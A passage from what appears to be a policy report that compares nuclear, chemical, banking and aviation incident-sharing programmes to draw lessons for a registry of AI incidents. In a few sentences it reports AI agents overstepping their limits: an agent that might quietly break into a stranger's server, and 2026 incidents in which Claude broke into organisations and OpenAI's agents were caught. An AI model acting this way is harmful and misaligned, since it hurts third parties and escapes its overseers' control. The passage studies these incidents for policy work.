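After the accident at Three Mile Island, which a registry might have prevented, American nuclear companies went much further than exchanging reports. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, causing the operators to misjudge how much water was in the reactor. They closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. On 28 March 1979, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there had never received the lesson from Davis-Besse, and part of the core melted.

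Within nine months the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Members report faults, and the institute's engineers work out which ones matter and send recommendations to every plant. Teams of inspectors, including staff borrowed from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and check whether it has acted on the recommendations, so members can't easily ignore them.

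Nuclear companies have an unusually direct interest in how well their competitors maintain their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. The companies also share the cost of an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance, every other reactor's owner must contribute, up to a limit that is now more than $150 million per reactor.

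INPO protects its members by keeping its findings confidential. A public-interest group sued for reports that the institute had voluntarily given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. In 1992 an appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them because companies would not normally have released such information to the public. The findings are much less private within the industry. The institute grades each plant and has announced the grades at a meeting of the companies' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has had to face peers who knew about it. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the grades when setting premiums.

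Peer pressure worked poorly on at least one company until the regulator stepped in. During the 1980s the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's directors, and its two top executives left the following year. Rees concluded that INPO's authority rested partly on the NRC, which had powers INPO lacked.

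American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. These figures are better evidence than a count of reports, because an automatic shutdown is hard to hide. How much the institute contributed to the improvement is unknown, since the commission also tightened its rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and several troubled plants closed permanently. Every company joined the institute, so there are no non-members to compare with.

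INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the early warning in 1977, found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's lid. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the government's had found the hole, although the acid had been leaking for years.

The case is also less encouraging for AI because the companies Rees studied, though they had much to lose from each other's accidents, barely competed with each other. In 1979 most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio could help one in Pennsylvania without losing a customer.

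### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and chemical companies faced public anger and the threat of new laws. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and in 1988 the main American trade association made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on issues such as pollution and plant safety, and each reported its own progress to the association.

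Responsible Care is more a code of conduct than a registry, but it shows what may happen when companies commit to improve and nobody checks. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They measured each facility's toxic releases, weighted by how dangerous each chemical was and adjusted for the facility's size and line of business. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The trade association running it had not expelled any company for breaking the codes.

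Their index does not translate easily into tonnes of pollution. Using data for 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant in their sample was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so members were in effect about four years behind similar non-members.

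Both studies rely on figures that companies reported to the government. If the programme led members to report more completely, some of the apparent difference would reflect that reporting rather than a real difference in pollution. Companies with poor records may also have joined to improve their reputations, although the researchers tried to allow for this.

In a companion study of accidents, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found the opposite result. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of about 69%. Accidents harm the company that causes them much more than steady pollution does. They injure its own workers, stop production and bring in reporters, so it has reasons to prevent them whether or not the association checks.

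By this logic, a registry without sanctions could help developers prevent failures that already hurt them, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. It would probably do less to prevent an agent from quietly breaking into a stranger's server, because the developer may never hear a complaint.

### Banks and cyberattacks

American banks founded the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999, after the US government asked essential industries to organise against cyberattacks. It is the best-known model for the AI sharing centre that the White House proposed in 2025. FS-ISAC says it has about 5,000 member firms in more than 70 countries. A bank sends it the details of an attack, such as the addresses an intruder used, and its staff pass them on.

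Members can submit reports anonymously, and a colour code tells readers how widely they may share each one. Leaving out a bank's name conceals its identity because there are thousands of members, but this would rarely work among six AI developers. The centre does not penalise banks that withhold reports. American regulators have encouraged membership since 2014, and since 2022 they have required banks to notify them of serious computer incidents within 36 hours, but this rule does not require banks to notify each other.

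In September 2012 attackers overwhelmed the websites of several large American banks. Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase were among the early victims, and the centre raised its alert level on 19 September. Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and PNC nevertheless suffered disruptions the following week. The warning may have helped them recover faster, but no one can observe what would have happened without it.

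FS-ISAC's own figures show growth in membership and activity. Neither measures safety, since reports increase when more banks join, criminals attack more often or software files reports automatically. No reliable public estimate exists of how many attacks the centre has stopped or how much money it has saved. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident sharing second among AI security priorities for importance but only sixth for cost-effectiveness, though both rankings are opinion.

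The centre does show that fierce competitors can share security information for more than 25 years. Banks compete for customers, but news of a robbery at one bank may make customers worry about all of them. However, banks mostly share information about attackers rather than about their own mistakes.

### Airlines' pooled data

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Partly in response, NASA opened a confidential reporting system for the whole industry in 1976.

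The US Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month from pilots and others in its early days. By the late 2010s it received around 100,000 a year, some 20 times as many. Fatal accidents became far rarer over the same period, so the number of reports was not a good measure of how dangerous flying was.

Since 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines have also pooled safety data through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, a programme run by the non-profit organisation MITRE. It combines data that aircraft record automatically with crews' voluntary reports, and contributing airlines now operate nearly all American commercial flights. The FAA agrees not to use the data to punish anyone, and the participants may not use it to compare one airline with another.

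Pooling data helps most when each airline sees too little to notice a pattern. For example, pilots approaching airports around San Francisco Bay kept receiving warnings that they were too close to the ground. The combined data showed where this happened across several airlines, and the FAA changed procedures there. But protecting the data also limits who can use it. In 2013 the Department of Transportation's inspector general criticised the FAA because the field inspectors who visited airlines had little access to the results.

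Supporters of the pooled programme often cite the industry's estimate that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but the programme did not exist for most of that decade. Airlines and regulators were already using findings from accident investigations and had installed better warning equipment in cockpits. From February 2009 until January 2025, no American passenger airliner had a crash that killed more than one person, which is consistent with data sharing being useful but does not prove it.

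That period ended on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators later counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had this information before the collision but had not closed the helicopter route.

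A registry of AI near misses could fail in the same way if the operator collected thousands of records and no one was responsible for deciding which ones required action. Members would then have evidence of a coming accident but notice it only after the accident had happened.

### What the more successful cases have in common

| Arrangement | Members | Does one member's accident hurt the others? | Can outsiders detect an incident? | Penalty for silence or neglect | Measured results |
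|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | States | Yes, through infection | Often | None beyond lost trust | Reluctant states disclose more often; long delays remain |
| Nuclear reporting between governments | States | Yes, through fallout and public opinion | Large releases, but few faults | None | No reliable estimate |
| INPO | Firms | Strongly, through regulation and shared liability | Yes: inspectors visit | Pressure from peers, premiums, and action by the regulator | Automatic shutdowns fell by more than 85%, with no comparison group |
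| Responsible Care before outside certification | Firms | Partly, through reputation | Accidents usually; pollution less easily | Expulsion, never used | About 16% more air pollution; about 69% fewer accidents |
| FS-ISAC | Firms | Partly, through common attackers and public confidence | Sometimes | None at the centre | No reliable estimate |
| Airlines' pooled data | Firms, with a regulator | Strongly, through public fear of flying | Often: radar and recorders | The regulator can act on evidence from elsewhere | Useful repairs, but the main fall in risk began earlier |

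Whether a registry's members are states or firms predicts little about how well it performs. Both groups include an arrangement whose effect nobody has measured, and firms have both the best and the worst records in the table. Nuclear power is a particularly helpful comparison because governments and firms each share lessons about the same reactors. The firms' institute has stronger tools, namely inspectors, an insurer and a regulator, and only a reluctance to admit outsiders prevents governments from adopting similar ones.

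A better predictor of how well a registry works seems to be whether members suffer from one another's accidents, whether outsiders can discover what a member has hidden, and whether somebody can punish a member that refuses to cooperate. INPO and the airlines largely meet all three conditions. Members of the chemical industry's association shared a reputation, but nobody expected the association to punish them. Under the International Health Regulations, countries are exposed to one another's outbreaks and outsiders can detect hidden ones, but the penalty often falls on the country that reported.

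Frontier developers bear some of the consequences of one another's incidents. After the incidents of 2026, the White House demanded reports from every AI company, including those whose agents had done nothing wrong. But a customer who loses confidence in one company's agent can switch to another's within minutes, and no law makes developers pay for each other's accidents. If six developers agreed to split equally the portion of any claim above $100 million, an accident that caused $700 million of damage would cost each of the other five $100 million. All six would then have a good reason to read one another's incident reports.

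Outside detection is weaker. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents, but two of the organisations that Claude broke into noticed nothing. The 36 experts from 12 countries who met in London in December 2025 to discuss AI incidents thought that incidents came to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*. Since then, METR and a few other evaluators have gained access inside two companies, which is the closest AI has come to INPO's visits. The developers chose to let them in, whereas a nuclear company that turned INPO away would have trouble with its insurer and its regulator.

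The same experts saw a gap in enforcement. Government AI safety institutes have much of the technical knowledge but cannot compel developers to act, and the regulators who can often lack that knowledge. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had both the knowledge and the power to close a plant. Existing AI statutes allow penalties for a developer that fails to report certain incidents to the authorities, but no regulator can make the developer share what it learned with competitors, or stop it from running agents if it refuses. Governments could change enforcement more quickly than the other two conditions.

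Six cases are too few to establish which conditions matter. Three conditions, each present or absent, make eight combinations, so even six perfectly measured cases would leave at least two untested. The two strongest cases, nuclear power and aviation, also have other things in common. Accidents in both can kill many people at once, both industries had powerful regulators long before they pooled their reports, and engineers in both know fairly well what a failure looks like. Any of these might explain the results equally well.

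Inspection may be a result of successful cooperation as well as a cause of it, because companies that already trust one another are more likely to accept inspectors.

Registries look more successful than they are because those that closed early left few records and are less likely to be studied. Suppose ten industries with favourable conditions each start a registry and eight of the registries collapse. Someone who studied only the two survivors would find favourable conditions and success in both cases, although only one in five registries succeeded. In 1996 the FAA proposed the Global Aviation Information Network, a worldwide network for sharing aviation safety data. It produced meetings and handbooks but never became the working global system its founders wanted, and few people outside aviation have heard of it.
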